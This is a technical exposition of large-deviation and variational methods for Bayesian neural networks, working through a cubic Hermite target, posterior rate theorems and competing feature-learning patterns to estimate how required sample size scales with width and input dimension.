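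A linear network with a single input shows how much this can save. Papagiannouli and colleagues calculate that, with n hidden neurons, the cost of moving V from its typical value v₀ to v is n times

½[v/v₀ − log(v/v₀) − 1].

Suppose v₀ = 1 and 100 neurons must produce an output of 30. If the variance stays fixed, the cost is 30²/2 = 450. The cost is lowest when the variance rises to 3.54. The change in variance then contributes 64 and the output term falls to 127, for a total of 191. For very large outputs, the cost grows in proportion to the output rather than to its square.

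Greater depth further raises the probability that a random network matches the target. With L linear hidden layers and a rescaled output y, Papagiannouli and colleagues find a rate that grows like |y|^(2/(L+1)), so two hidden layers give a power of ⅔. This growth is too slow for the Chernoff bound to be informative, because the average of e^(tA) is infinite for every t > 0. E(α) is then zero even though strong alignment remains extremely rare. ReLU networks with two or more hidden layers have the same problem. A bounded activation such as erf in the last hidden layer avoids it, because V is then bounded above. Rubin and colleagues also use −log p_A(α) in place of E(α), where p_A is the prior density of the alignment. They justify this with a saddle-point approximation that needs a finite average of e^(tA), but the density itself is meaningful even when that average is infinite.

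### The cubic target, worked through

Rubin and colleagues carry out the calculation for a two-layer erf network with d independent standard Gaussian inputs. The target is the cubic Hermite polynomial

y(x) = (z³ − 3z)/√6, with z = w*·x,

where w* is a fixed direction of unit length. This cubic has no overlap with any constant, linear or quadratic function, which is what makes it hard for a lazy network.

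Averaging over the output weights removes them and leaves identical factors, one for each hidden neuron:

E_prior[e^(tA)] = ( E_w[exp(t²g(w)²/2N)] )^N.

Repeated integration by parts gives the overlap of one neuron with the target. If β = w·w* is the neuron's weight along the target direction, then

g(w)² = (8/3π) · [β²/(1 + 2|w|²)]³.

(Rubin and colleagues print 4/9π, the value for a cubic divided by 3! instead of √3!. The change does not affect the scaling with d.) They then replace the squared length of the other weights by its prior average, about 1, which turns the denominator into 3 + 2β². Only β remains, and the tilted distribution of a hidden neuron is

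p_t(β) ∝ exp(−dβ²/2 + t²g(β)²/2N).

The first term is the prior, which holds β near zero. The second pushes β outwards, though with limited force, since erf saturates and g² cannot exceed 1/3π. Setting the derivative with respect to t to zero gives

t = α / E_t[g²],

where E_t is the average over p_t. This average itself depends on t, so the equation needs a numerical solution, but it involves only one-dimensional integrals. The energy follows as tα − N log E_β[exp(t²g²/2N)], with β drawn from its prior.

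For N = d = 40 and α = 1, the solution is t ≈ 381 and E ≈ 376. The tilted distribution has a central peak that looks like the prior and two side peaks near β = ±1.7, more than ten prior standard deviations from zero. The side peaks hold about 9% of the probability, which corresponds to three to four of the 40 neurons. The random network therefore matches the target through a few very unusual neurons, while the rest look like typical draws from the prior.

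A lazy network would have v ≈ 5.4 × 10⁻⁶ and a cost of about 93,000. With κ = 1 and k = 1.46, the corresponding thresholds are about 515 examples for the network that can shift its hidden weights and 127,000 for the lazy one.

Fixing the length of the other weights is a good approximation for ordinary neurons but a worse one for neurons at a side peak, where smaller weights in the other directions raise g² substantially. If these weights can also adjust, their squared length falls from 1 to roughly a quarter and the energy falls to about 310. With N = d, the energy grows in proportion to d in both cases, so the approximation changes the constant but not the scaling.

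### Does the posterior take the same route?

Rubin and colleagues compared the calculation with 300 networks trained by Langevin dynamics, with N = d = 40, P = 40d = 1,600 and κ = 1. They recorded the overlap between each hidden neuron's pre-activation and the linear function w*·x, which amounts to measuring β. The distribution in the trained networks closely matched the tilted prior, including the side peaks formed by separate groups of neurons far from zero. The 300 networks contain 12,000 hidden neurons, so the histogram can show features down to a frequency of about one in 10,000. The side peaks are far more common than that.

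In a second test, they set N = d, varied d, and estimated the sample size at which mean alignment reached 0.1. In both theory and experiment, this sample size grew in proportion to d, rather than to d³ as it would for a lazy network.

The tilted distribution does not depend on the training data, so its match with trained networks needs an explanation. Rubin and colleagues reason that the most probable way for a network to align with the target under the prior should also be the most probable way under the posterior. This holds if networks of equal alignment all fit the data about equally well, because the likelihood then cancels.

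It can fail when two routes leave different errors outside the target direction, which alignment does not measure. With enough examples, the posterior then gives more weight to the route with the smaller error, even if that route is less probable under the prior.

Rubin and colleagues offer a further check by deriving an approximate equation for the posterior itself. It coincides with the prior equation as κ → 0 and α → 1. The reason is easy to see if the training error depends on alignment alone. The posterior then minimises

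E(α) + P(1 − α)²/2κ.

The slope of E is t, so the minimum satisfies α = 1 − κt/P. At that alignment the two equations agree for any ridge. With t ≈ 381 and P = 1,600, the predicted alignment is 0.76. Because the posterior derivation also assumes that components outside the target direction vanish, the agreement between the equations cannot test that assumption. Comparison with trained networks tests it for one architecture and one target.

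### Rate functions for whole kernels

For several inputs at once, a matrix takes the place of the variance V. On a finite set of inputs, the kernel of a layer with n neurons is an average of n matrices, one per neuron. Given the kernel of the previous layer, these matrices are independent and identically distributed. Cramér's theorem, which generalises the coin calculation to averages of independent vectors or matrices, then supplies the cost J(K′|K) of obtaining kernel K′ from kernel K. The costs add up across layers:

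I_ℓ(K′) = min over K of { I_{ℓ−1}(K) + J(K′|K) }.

The total is zero only at the wide-network kernel, which is what a typical random network has.

Macci, Pacchiarotti and Torrisi (2024) proved a result of this kind for bounded activations and a finite set of inputs. Andreis, Bassetti and Hirsch (2025) treated the kernel as a function over a continuum of inputs, under growth conditions that exclude ReLU. Vogel's *Large Deviations of Gaussian Neural Networks with ReLU activation* (2024) added ReLU, again for finitely many inputs. Macci and colleagues found that an inequality in that proof, used to show that the layer cost behaves well in the limit, fails for a ReLU shifted by a small constant. They closed this gap with convex analysis and extended the theorem to the whole output function, on any compact set of inputs and for any activation of bounded slope. Bassetti, De Palma and Ladelli (2026),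 in *Large deviation principles for convolutional Bayesian neural networks*, proved the counterpart for convolutional networks, where the number of channels replaces width.

These theorems describe random networks and, in some cases, posteriors. Large deviations of the training process are still mostly an open problem, although *Large deviations of one-hidden-layer neural networks* (2024) treats part of the single-hidden-layer case.

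Applying the contraction principle to the functional theorem also gives a rate for the rescaled alignment A/√n, if the test inputs lie in a compact set. But the theorem keeps the input dimension fixed as the width grows, while Rubin and colleagues let N and d grow together and use Gaussian inputs, which are not confined to a compact set. The theorem therefore supports their mechanism, in which rare outputs come with rare kernels, but does not prove their scaling laws.

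### The posterior theorem

Papagiannouli and colleagues add data. They fix a finite set of training and test inputs and study the rescaled output h = f/√n. Under the prior, its rate is

I_prior(h) = min over K of { ½hᵀK⁻¹h + I(K) },

where I(K) is the cost of the last hidden kernel. This is the earlier trade-off between α²/2v and the cost of v, now with a vector of outputs and a matrix of covariances. The posterior weights each network by exp(−n·loss), with the loss equal to half the squared training error. Its rate is

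I_post(h) = min over K of { ½ Σᵢ (h(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + ½hᵀK⁻¹h + I(K) } + constant.

The most probable prediction therefore comes from a joint minimum over the output and the kernel. In Gaussian-process regression only the output can move.

The proof rests on Varadhan's lemma, which turns an exponential average into a minimum. For a suitable function ψ,

−(1/n) log E_prior[exp(−nψ(h))] → min over h of { ψ(h) + I_prior(h) }.

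When ψ is the training loss, the left-hand side is the free energy per neuron. A posterior average is a ratio of two such integrals, so the posterior rate is the prior rate plus the loss, shifted by a constant so that its minimum is zero. The basic lemma requires ψ to be bounded. Squared error is unbounded, but a stronger version of the lemma covers it because the loss is never negative.

For a given kernel, the minimum over outputs has a closed form. What remains is an objective for the kernel alone:

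I(K) + ½yᵀ(K_D + 1)⁻¹y,

where K_D is the part of K on the training inputs and 1 is the identity matrix. The data term matches the data-fit term in the Gaussian free energy. The log-determinant term has disappeared because, for a fixed number of examples, it stays bounded while everything else grows with n.

This objective shows why the posterior kernel differs from the prior one. I(K) is at its minimum at the wide-network kernel, so a small change in the kernel barely increases it. The data term falls steadily as the kernel grows, so some small change reduces the total unless all the targets are zero. In the single-input linear network with v₀ = 1 and a training target of 3, the kernel moves from 1 to 2.76. The prediction at that input rises from 1.5 to 2.2, and the free energy per neuron drops from 2.25 to 1.57.

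### Why the likelihood has to grow with width

The factor n in exp(−n·loss) lets the data change the kernel even in a very wide network. Under the prior, the probability of a kernel near K decays roughly as exp(−n·I(K)), so a likelihood that doesn't scale with n cannot offset this decay when n is large. Bassetti and colleagues prove that with an ordinary Gaussian likelihood, a fixed noise level and a fixed number of examples, the kernel has the same rate function under the posterior as under the prior. The posterior kernel therefore concentrates on the wide-network kernel whatever the data are, which they interpret as lazy learning.

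In terms of the original output f, the strengthened loss is

½ Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − √n·yᵢ)².

The theorem thus describes a network with ordinary unit noise whose targets are √n times larger than usual. More data can have a similar effect. In Rubin and colleagues' experiments, the noise level stayed fixed but the number of examples grew with the width, so the total influence of the data grew as fast as the penalty for changing the kernel. The theorem does not cover that limit because it assumes a fixed number of examples.

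### Experiments with one hidden layer

Papagiannouli and colleagues computed the rates numerically for networks with one-dimensional inputs and outputs. Their training set has six inputs, the integers from −3 to 2, with a step function as the target. For a ReLU network under the prior, the rate matches the fixed-kernel quadratic near an output of zero but differs from it further out, where the optimal kernel also changes. Under the posterior, the optimal kernel differs from the wide-network kernel at every output they examined, including the most probable one. The two theories' predictions are close in some regions but diverge as the test input moves away from the training data.

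To test the prior rate, they drew ten million random networks at each of four widths: 32, 64, 128 and 256. The measured tail exponents approached the theoretical curve as the width increased. But ten million samples cannot measure a probability much below 10⁻⁷, which corresponds to a rate of 0.50 at width 32 and only 0.063 at width 256. The widest networks therefore test the theory only near typical outputs, where the fixed-kernel curve is also a good approximation. Evidence about the non-Gaussian tails comes mainly from the narrower networks.

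They also sampled the posterior of a network with 128 hidden neurons at a test input of 5, which they chose because the two theories differ more there. With the strengthened likelihood, the rescaled output concentrated around the predicted mode, with a mean of 1.936 and a standard deviation of 0.187. With the ordinary scaling, the mean was 1.879 and the standard deviation was 1.977.

Most of that narrowing would occur even with a fixed kernel. Dividing the output by √128 reduces a standard deviation of 1.977 to 0.175, close to the measured 0.187. The means differ by 0.057, about a third of the narrower standard deviation. The samples are consistent with the large-deviation prediction, but they are only weak evidence that the kernel has changed.

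The calculation is feasible because the problem is small. Six training inputs and one test input give a symmetric kernel matrix with 28 independent entries, and each trial matrix needs a separate optimisation to find its cost. With the 1,600 training inputs used for the cubic target, the matrix would have about 1.3 million independent entries.

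## The variational energy: replacing an intractable integral with a cost per layer

The calculation for the cubic target reduced to one-dimensional integrals because the network had a single hidden layer, whose neurons are independent under the prior. Neurons in a second hidden layer all receive the same random signals from the first, so the average E_prior[e^(tA)] no longer splits into one factor per neuron. Rubin and colleagues therefore estimate the energy E(α) by applying a variational inequality to the signals inside the network.

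### The alignment density as an integral over signals

Take a network with L hidden layers, write h_i^l(x) for the pre-activation of neuron i in layer l, and scale the target so that ⟨y, y⟩ = 1. The N_l neurons of layer l define a kernel

K̂_l(x, x′) = (1/N_l) Σᵢ φ(h_i^l(x)) φ(h_i^l(x′)),

and the inputs define K̂₀(x, x′) = x·x′/d. The hat marks a kernel that varies from one random network to the next.

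Fix the signals of layer l − 1. Each pre-activation in layer l is then a sum of fixed signals with independent Gaussian weights, which makes it a Gaussian process with kernel K̂_{l−1}. As with one hidden layer, the alignment is then Gaussian given the last layer's signals, with variance V = ⟨y, K̂_L, y⟩. Multiplying these densities and integrating over all the signals gives

p_A(α) = ∫ N(α; 0, V) · ∏_l ∏_i N(h_i^l; 0, K̂_{l−1}) dh,

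where N(u; 0, C) is the Gaussian density with mean zero and covariance C. This is exact. The integral is hard because each K̂_{l−1} depends on the signals of the layer below and enters the next layer's density through its inverse and its determinant.

### The Feynman–Bogoliubov inequality

Physicists write a positive integrand as e^(−S) and treat S as an energy. Choose a trial distribution q = e^(−H)/Z_q with an energy H simple enough to average over. The Feynman–Bogoliubov inequality is

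−log ∫ e^(−S) dh ≤ −log Z_q + E_q[S − H].

The free energy of the hard system is at most the free energy of the simple system plus the average of the hard system's energy minus the simple system's, taken over the simple system's distribution. Kuzemsky (2015), in *Variational Principle of Bogoliubov and Generalized Mean Fields in Many-Particle Interacting Systems*, reviews the long use of this bound in the theory of magnets and superconductors.

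This is the variational inequality for the evidence in another notation, and Jensen's inequality proves it in the same way. Since log q = −H − log Z_q, the right-hand side of the Feynman–Bogoliubov inequality equals E_q[S + log q]. For the alignment density, e^(−S) is the prior density p(h) of the signals times N(α; 0, V), so

−log p_A(α) ≤ E_q[α²/2V + ½ log 2πV] + KL(q‖p).

The condition A = α replaces the training data, and the first term replaces the average misfit. The bound is exact when q is the distribution of signals among random networks with alignment α.

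A closely related inequality applies to E(α), the divergence of the tilted distribution from the prior. Any other distribution over networks with mean alignment α has a divergence from the prior of at least E(α). Dymetman (2026) derives this standard result in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*.

To use this, let the hidden signals follow q and shift the output weights. For a given hidden layer, moving the mean alignment to m costs m²/2V. The cheapest way to reach an overall mean of α is to set m in proportion to V, and the total is then

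E(α) ≤ KL(q‖p) + α²/(2E_q[V]).

This version contains only the average of V and has no logarithm of it.

### A cost for each neuron and a cost for the target

To get a formula that can be worked by hand, Rubin and colleagues replace each K̂_l by its average K_l under the trial distribution. They give every neuron an independent Gaussian trial distribution, with mean function μ and covariance Q. For a neuron whose prior covariance is K, twice the divergence from the prior is

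Tr(K⁻¹Q − I) + ⟨μ, K⁻¹, μ⟩ − log det(K⁻¹Q).

They drop the logarithm and call the rest Δ. At α = 1 the variational energy is then

Ẽ = ½ (Σ_l Σ_i Δ_{l,i} + a_y), with a_y = 1/⟨y, K_L, y⟩.

The factor of ½ is often dropped because the analysis concerns only scaling with width and dimension. Δ is the energy added by making a neuron unlike a random one. The other term, a_y, is the energy of producing the target from the last kernel. Changing some neurons lowers the total energy when it reduces a_y by more than the Δ it adds.

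If a neuron keeps its prior distribution, then Q = K and μ = 0, so Δ = 0. If every neuron does this, the network is lazy and only a_y remains. For the cubic target with N = d = 40, a_y is about 186,000, and half of that is the 93,000 found earlier for the lazy network.

Suppose instead that the neuron's signal stays Gaussian with mean zero, but its variance along one eigenfunction of K grows by a factor D. Only one term of the trace changes, so Δ = D − 1, which is approximately D when D is large. Δ does not depend on the original eigenvalue.

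In the third case, a neuron aligns with the linear function w*·x, so its mean is μ₀ w*·x for some number μ₀. The input kernel x·x′/d has eigenvalue 1/d for this function, so Δ = μ₀²d, which is about d when μ₀ is close to 1. At d = 40, a random neuron's weight along w* has a standard deviation of 0.16, so μ₀ = 1 is a shift of more than six standard deviations.

The cubic target gives a check on these formulas, because the solution for its energy is known. If three of the 40 neurons have their weight along w* centred on 1.78, with the variance unchanged, and the other 37 stay at the prior, the three contribute a total Δ of 380. Each has a squared overlap with the cubic of about 0.033, which makes a_y about 403 and Ẽ about 392. The large-deviation equation gives an energy of 376 under the same simplification, in which the other weights of each neuron keep their prior length. With κ = 1 and k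 = 1.46, these energies give thresholds of 537 and 515 examples.

Most of the gap arises because the trial distribution is restricted to three particular neurons with a fixed sign for each, although 9,880 choices of neurons and eight choices of signs would do equally well. An equal mixture of all these combinations lowers the bound by log(79,040), or 11.3, to about 380.

### Excess weight decay

The costs have a simple meaning in terms of weights. Let a neuron with n inputs have incoming weights a₁, …, a_n. Rubin and colleagues show that its kernel penalty ⟨h, K̂⁻¹, h⟩ equals n Σ aⱼ², provided the incoming signals are linearly independent as functions. (If they are not, several weight vectors give the same signal, and the penalty picks out the shortest.) A random neuron has an average penalty of n. Subtracting this leaves

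Δ = n (E_q[Σ aⱼ²] − 1),

the amount by which weight decay rises when the neuron learns its feature. The other term fits the same picture: a_y is the smallest value of N_L Σ aᵢ², over output weights, that brings the alignment to 1.

In the cubic example, the hidden layer's penalty averages 1,600 under the prior, and the three locked neurons add 380. The output weights' penalty is typically 40 and rises by 403. Under Langevin training at temperature κ, each increase contributes half its value to the energy, in units of κ. The variational energy is therefore roughly the extra weight decay needed to represent the target.

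This form is more convenient when weights do not belong to separate neurons. In a convolutional network, the same input weights act on every patch of an image. In an attention layer, a d × d matrix determines how much each position attends to the others. Rubin and colleagues give its entries a prior variance of 1/d², so raising one entry from its typical size of 1/d to M/d adds about M² to the variational energy.

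### Alignment with the target and production of the target

The term a_y puts a price on an output with the right component along y, whatever else the output contains. Producing y and nothing else would cost ½⟨y, K⁻¹, y⟩, the kernel penalty. For a target of unit size, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

1/⟨y, K, y⟩ ≤ ⟨y, K⁻¹, y⟩,

with equality only if y is an eigenfunction of K. (One equation in Rubin and colleagues' appendix has the right-hand form where their derivation gives the left.)

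The difference can be large. Suppose y is an equal mixture of two eigenfunctions with eigenvalues 0.1 and 0.001. Then 1/⟨y, K, y⟩ is about 20, while ⟨y, K⁻¹, y⟩ is 505. The lowest-energy output with alignment 1 consists almost entirely of the first eigenfunction, with twice the coefficient it has in y. Its test error is 0.96, barely below the error of 1 from always outputting zero.

Suppose a fraction ε of the target's squared size lies on an eigenfunction whose eigenvalue is r times smaller than that of the rest. The two quantities agree only if εr is much less than 1. With r = 100, ε = 0.01 is enough to double the ratio between them.

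The two costs also agree when the network has amplified the relevant function so strongly that it is nearly an eigenfunction. Rubin and colleagues tested this numerically with two ReLU layers of 2,000 and 1,000 neurons and 120-dimensional inputs. They amplified one feature in the first layer by a factor D and measured both costs for the square of that feature in the next kernel. Both fell as D⁻², and the two curves matched.

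The cubic target is more problematic. A neuron locked on to w*·x outputs an erf of w*·x, and at a weight of 1.78 its overlap with the linear function is 3.6 times as large as its overlap with the cubic, and opposite in sign. A network that reaches A = 1 through its locked neurons alone therefore has a linear component of about −3.6, which adds 13 to the test error.

Training data would suppress such an output, so other neurons must cancel the linear part. If the ordinary neurons do this without changing their own distribution, the log probability falls by about 610 at d = 40, compared with 392 for the alignment itself. Locked neurons with differing weights may be able to do it with a smaller drop. Both drops grow in proportion to d, so an estimate based on alignment alone scales correctly but can miss a large constant.

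### Testing the approximations

For the cubic target, V varies widely between networks drawn from the prior, with a standard deviation of about 84% of its mean at N = d = 40. Rubin and colleagues argue that V varies little because it is a sum over many neurons, but here a few neurons dominate the sum because a neuron's squared overlap with the cubic grows as the sixth power of its weight along w*. Under the trial distribution with three locked neurons, the standard deviation is only 10% of the mean and E_q[1/V] exceeds 1/E_q[V] by about 1%, so the average is accurate where the formula uses it. The bound on the Chernoff energy already contains E_q[V], so averaging the last kernel introduces no error there.

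Replacing the kernel K̂ with its average is harder to justify between hidden layers. Inversion is a convex operation on positive matrices, so the average of K̂⁻¹ is at least the inverse of the average K̂, and using the inverse of the average understates the layer's contribution to the energy. Rank is also a problem, because given the first hidden layer, every signal in the second is a combination of only N₁ functions. A trial distribution that draws the two layers independently almost always produces second-layer signals that are not such combinations. These signals have zero probability under the prior, so the exact bound is infinite.

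Averaging the kernels hides this difficulty without resolving it. A trial distribution over weights avoids it, because independent Gaussian weights always produce signals that are possible given the layer below. The distribution's divergence from the prior is finite and easy to compute. Combined with the inequality for E(α), the trial distribution gives a true upper bound at any depth, as long as E_q[V] can be calculated. Kernel theories that solve for a self-consistent average also include the first-order effect of fluctuations, which the variational formula omits.

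**Dropped logarithms.** The term ½ log 2πV is harmless here: it is about −2 for the three-neuron trial, beside a cost of 201. The logarithm in each neuron's divergence matters more. The full cost of an amplified variance is proportional to D − 1 − log D, which the formula shortens to D − 1:

| Change in variance | Δ | With the logarithm kept |
|---|---|---|
| D = 2 | 1 | 0.31 |
| D = 10 | 9 | 6.7 |
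| D = 100 | 99 | 94 |
| D = 0.27 in each of 39 directions | −28 | 23 |

The approximation introduces little error for large D. Near D = 1 it greatly overstates the cost, because the true cost is quadratic in D − 1 there. For D below 1 it has the wrong sign, giving a negative cost to a neuron that shrinks its variance when the true cost is positive.

The last row shows roughly how far a locked neuron's other 39 weights shrink in the cubic problem when they can adjust. With the logarithm kept, a three-neuron trial of this kind has an energy of about 320, close to the 310 found earlier. Without the logarithm, minimising over all Gaussians would shrink every unused direction to zero. Rubin and colleagues avoid this by comparing only distributions that shift a mean or amplify a variance.

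Their treatment of locked neurons also needs correcting. It fixes each neuron's overlap with the feature at a single value, but a distribution with zero spread has an infinite divergence from any Gaussian prior. If the overlap instead keeps the prior's spread around the shifted mean, the divergence is exactly μ₀²d/2.

**Independent neurons and layers.** *New Understanding of the Bethe Approximation and the Replica Method* (2013) explains that a minimum over product distributions is never lower than the minimum over all distributions, so assuming independence can only raise the variational bound. In the cubic example with fixed lengths, the total excess is 16 out of 376, even with neurons that are independent and individually chosen.

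The error can be worse for quantities derived from the free energy. The first application Kuzemsky records is to the Ising model of a magnet, in which each atom's spin points up or down and tends to match its neighbours. A trial distribution with independent spins predicts a magnetic phase below a temperature equal to the total coupling of one spin to the others. A one-dimensional chain with nearest-neighbour coupling never magnetises at any temperature above zero, so this prediction is wrong, although the bound on the chain's free energy is still correct. The threshold P* is also derived from the free energy, and a correct bound on that energy does not guarantee that the network learns by the mechanism in the trial distribution.

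The variational energy is only as good as the best trial distribution on the list. With the lazy pattern alone, the estimate for the cubic would be 93,000 instead of 392. A richer family can be hard to find. *Ab initio Canonical Sampling based on Variational Inference* (Castellano, Bottin and colleagues, 2022) uses the same inequality to simulate materials, and compares a flexible trial distribution with a Gaussian one for atomic displacements. The Gaussian method overestimated some vibration frequencies in hot silicon, never converged for a high-temperature phase of uranium, and cannot describe a liquid. For neural networks, no general test shows that a list of patterns is complete.

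### Which way the errors point

The Chernoff bound gave a necessary condition for learning:

P ≥ (2κ/k) E(α).

The variational step gives E(α) ≤ Ẽ when Ẽ includes every term. This inequality does not combine with the first. An upper bound on E(α) does not limit how small E(α) can be, so a network could learn with fewer than (2κ/k)Ẽ examples in a way that none of the trial distributions represents. Having (2κ/k)Ẽ examples does not guarantee learning either, because the first inequality gives only a necessary condition.

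A lower bound on the energy would repair the argument. Kuzemsky gives a two-sided form of the Bogoliubov inequality, but its lower bound requires an average over the true distribution. Here, computing that average means sampling random networks that already align with the target, which the method was meant to avoid. For one hidden layer, the Chernoff formula gives a lower bound tα − log E_prior[e^(tA)] on E(α) for every t > 0. The trial distributions supply upper bounds, so the energy is then bounded on both sides. In deeper networks, the average E_prior[e^(tA)] is as intractable as the original integral.

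Once terms have been dropped, Ẽ need not be an upper bound on E(α). Castellano and colleagues give a mild example from materials science, where they compared the variational free energy of three systems with a reference value. For silicon and for an aluminium–copper alloy, the supposed upper bound was below the reference, by 0.2 and 0.3 meV per atom. This would be impossible under the exact inequality, but their calculation used a truncated expansion for one term and numerical integration for the rest. Their errors were tiny, whereas dropping the logarithm in the network formula for a neuron with shrunken weights changes its Δ by about 50.

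The errors act on the estimated sample size as follows.

| Step | Effect on the estimate | Size in a worked example |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood set to at most 1, and Jensen's inequality for Z | Down | 12.5 examples against 150 (linear network, κ = 1) |
| Chernoff energy in place of the tail probability | Down | Energy 12.5 against 15.1 (same network) |
| Independent neurons in a fixed pattern | Up | Energy 392 against 376 (cubic) |
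| Best pattern missing from the list | Up | Energy 93,000 against 376 (cubic, lazy pattern only) |
| Logarithm dropped, variance amplified | Up | Δ of 9 against 6.7 at D = 10 |
| Logarithm dropped, variance reduced | Down | Δ of −28 against 23 |
| Kernels between hidden layers averaged | Down | No effect with one hidden layer |
| Alignment required instead of the whole target | Down | Up to 610 left out (cubic) |

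Scale arguments introduce another error, which can be positive or negative, because they replace constants of order one with 1. For the cubic, treating a locked neuron's squared overlap with the target as 1 instead of 0.033 makes a_y thirty times too small.

Because the errors go in both directions, (2κ/k)Ẽ is an estimate of scale, not a bound. Rubin and colleagues use it this way, taking P* to be proportional to the smallest Ẽ on their list. An error that multiplies the energy by a fixed factor doesn't change how the energy depends on width and dimension. But a pattern missing from the list can change the exponent. With only the lazy pattern on the list, the predicted sample size for the cubic would grow as d³, whereas in the trained networks it grew as d.

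## Comparing patterns of feature learning: predictions and experiments

Rubin and colleagues take their trial patterns from earlier theories of feature learning, estimate the variational energy of each by hand, and pick the one with the lowest energy. The result predicts how P* scales with the sizes of the network and the input, and what the neurons of a trained network should look like. The estimates omit constants of order one, so an energy given below as 40 could in fact be several times larger.

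### The trial patterns

A feature Φ is a function of the input, such as the linear function w*·x. Each neuron follows one of the patterns below, where K is the kernel of the previous layer.

| Pattern | Signal of the neuron | Energy added per neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Lazy | Gaussian with covariance K | 0 |
| Amplified variance | Gaussian with mean zero, variance along Φ larger by a factor D | D |
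| Specialisation | A fixed component μΦ, other directions as in the lazy pattern | μ²⟨Φ, K⁻¹, Φ⟩ |
| Weak specialisation of a whole layer | The same, with a small μ of either sign in every neuron | μ²⟨Φ, K⁻¹, Φ⟩ |

Rubin and colleagues call weak specialisation of a whole layer "magnetisation". Neurons in the same layer can follow different patterns, as can different layers, so a short list of patterns covers many combinations. Specialisation can set in abruptly as the amount of data grows. Rubin and colleagues suggest this is linked to grokking, in which a network starts to generalise long after it has fitted its training set.

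### How a feature passes to the next layer

A change in one layer alters the kernel that the next layer receives. Suppose M of a layer's N neurons lock on to Φ with μ = 1. All M of them output the same function ψ = φ(Φ), so the next kernel is

K(x, x′) = A(x, x′) + c ψ(x)ψ(x′), with c = M/N,

where A comes from the ordinary neurons. The added term has rank one, meaning that on its own it can only produce multiples of ψ. The Sherman–Morrison formula gives the inverse of a matrix after such an addition. If R_A = ⟨ψ, A⁻¹, ψ⟩ is the squared norm of ψ without the locked neurons, the new squared norm is

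R_K = R_A/(1 + cR_A).

When cR_A is large, the norm is close to 1/c, or N/M. For example, if R_A = 64,000 and one neuron in 40 aligns with the target, the norm falls to 39.98.

The target y is rarely ψ itself, but this has little effect on the cost of alignment, a_y = 1/⟨y, K, y⟩. Since A has no negative eigenvalues, ⟨y, K, y⟩ is at least c⟨y, ψ⟩², and a_y is at most N/(M⟨y, ψ⟩²). For any target with an order-one overlap with ψ, a_y is therefore of order N/M or less. When the locked neurons have different strengths, the sum of their μ² replaces M. This substitution is exact for ReLU, whose output is proportional to μ, but for erf it holds only while μ is small.

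The next layer's nonlinearity spreads a feature's amplified variance to powers of that feature. For a fully connected network, the next kernel is a power series in the covariance Q of the pre-activations. If Q contains the rank-one term DλΦ(x)Φ(x′), where λ is the feature's original eigenvalue, then the m-th power of Q contains another, (Dλ)ᵐΦᵐ(x)Φᵐ(x′). The same formula gives a degree-m polynomial in Φ a penalty of about (Dλ)⁻ᵐ. Setting D = 1 gives the rule for a lazy layer, which preserves the relative scale of the features it receives.

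The argument assumes that the rest of the kernel is poor at producing Φᵐ. Rubin and colleagues find this plausible because a finite layer spans only a small part of function space and kernel eigenvalues often decay quickly. Their measurement of D⁻² decay for a squared feature, made with independent input coordinates, supports the assumption. They repeated the test on 250-dimensional inputs whose k-th covariance eigenvalue is k^(−1.1), so that a few directions dominate. Two layers of 3,000 neurons, with a rescaling step between them, again gave D⁻² decay over a limited range of D. Making everything four times larger roughly doubled that range. These tests all concern squares, but the next calculation needs a cube, which no similar test covers. Rubin and colleagues present the rules as heuristics and leave proofs to later work.

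### Two layers and a cubic target

The target is the same cubic polynomial in z = w*·x as before. The input kernel can express only linear functions, so the only useful feature is z, with eigenvalue 1/d.

If all neurons are lazy, the whole cost is a_y, which is of order d³. If all N neurons amplify their variance along z by D, the hidden layer adds ND and the cubic's cost drops to (d/D)³. The total,

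ND + (d/D)³,

is smallest at D of order (d³/N)^(1/4), where it is of order (Nd)^(3/4). If instead M neurons lock on to z, each adds d and the target costs N/M:

dM + N/M.

The product of these two terms is always Nd, so their sum is smallest when they are equal. This gives M = √(N/d) and an energy of order √(Nd).

| Pattern | Lowest energy | Best parameter at N = d = 40 | Energy at N = d = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
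| Lazy | d³ | none | 64,000 |
| Amplified variance | (Nd)^(3/4) | D = 6.3 | 253 |
| Specialisation | √(Nd) | M = 1 | 40 |

Specialisation has the lowest energy because a neuron's overlap with the cubic rises so steeply with its weight along w* that a large change to one neuron achieves more than small changes to all 40.

If we restore the constants from the earlier trial, in which a locked neuron has weight 1.78 and squared overlap 0.033, the energy becomes ½(3.17dM + 30N/M). Its minimum is about 9.8√(Nd), at M = 3.1√(N/d). This explains why the fuller calculation gave three or four locked neurons and an energy of 376, while the scale estimate gives one neuron and an energy of 40.

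For a polynomial of degree m, the three energies are dᵐ, (Nd)^(m/(m+1)) and √(Nd). If the target is linear (m = 1) and N is proportional to d, all three are of order d, so feature learning changes only the constant factor.

Lazy learning has the lowest energy for the cubic only when √(Nd) exceeds d³, or N > d⁵, which is about 100 million hidden neurons at d = 40. Real networks are far narrower, so the d³ scaling of lazy networks is a poor guide to their performance. Work on related tasks supports this. Göring, Nam and colleagues state in *How feature learning breaks the curse of dimensionality in isotropic data* that fixed-kernel limits need dᵏ samples for k-bit parity and similar targets. They attribute the better performance of trained networks to a strong difference that develops between the weights on relevant and irrelevant coordinates.

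### Tests with two layers

In the earlier experiments with N = d, the sample size needed to reach alignment 0.1 grew in proportion to d, as specialisation predicts. This counts against amplified variance as well as lazy learning. Amplified variance predicts that the sample size grows as d^(3/2), which would be a rise of about 23-fold between d = 10 and d = 80 instead of eightfold.

Symmetry guarantees part of this agreement. A fully connected network with Gaussian weights has no preferred input direction, so with isotropic inputs its average prediction can favour only directions in the span of the training inputs. On average, the span of P random inputs contains a fraction P/d of the squared length of w*. Appreciable alignment therefore requires P of order d whatever the mechanism, and the experiment shows that trained networks come within a constant factor of this minimum.

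The constants agree less well. Rubin and colleagues plot lines of 42d for theory and 24d for experiment, a factor of 1.75 apart. The theory also assumes alignment near 1, while the experiment uses 0.1. For A ≥ 0.1, one neuron locked at a weight of about 1.2 is enough, and the energy is only about 45. With κ = 1 and k = 1.46, the lower bound is then about 60 examples at N = d = 40, or 1.5 per dimension. Even the smaller of the two plotted slopes is more than 15 times that. The energy for full alignment gives a closer value, 13 examples per dimension, but the experiment doesn't require full alignment.

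The measured alignment also rose slowly, to only about 0.3 at 80 examples per dimension. If the training error depended on alignment alone, the formula α = 1 − κt/P would give 0.88 at that point for d = 40 and κ = 1. The measured value is probably lower because the energy of alignment leaves out the penalty for cancelling the locked neurons' linear output.

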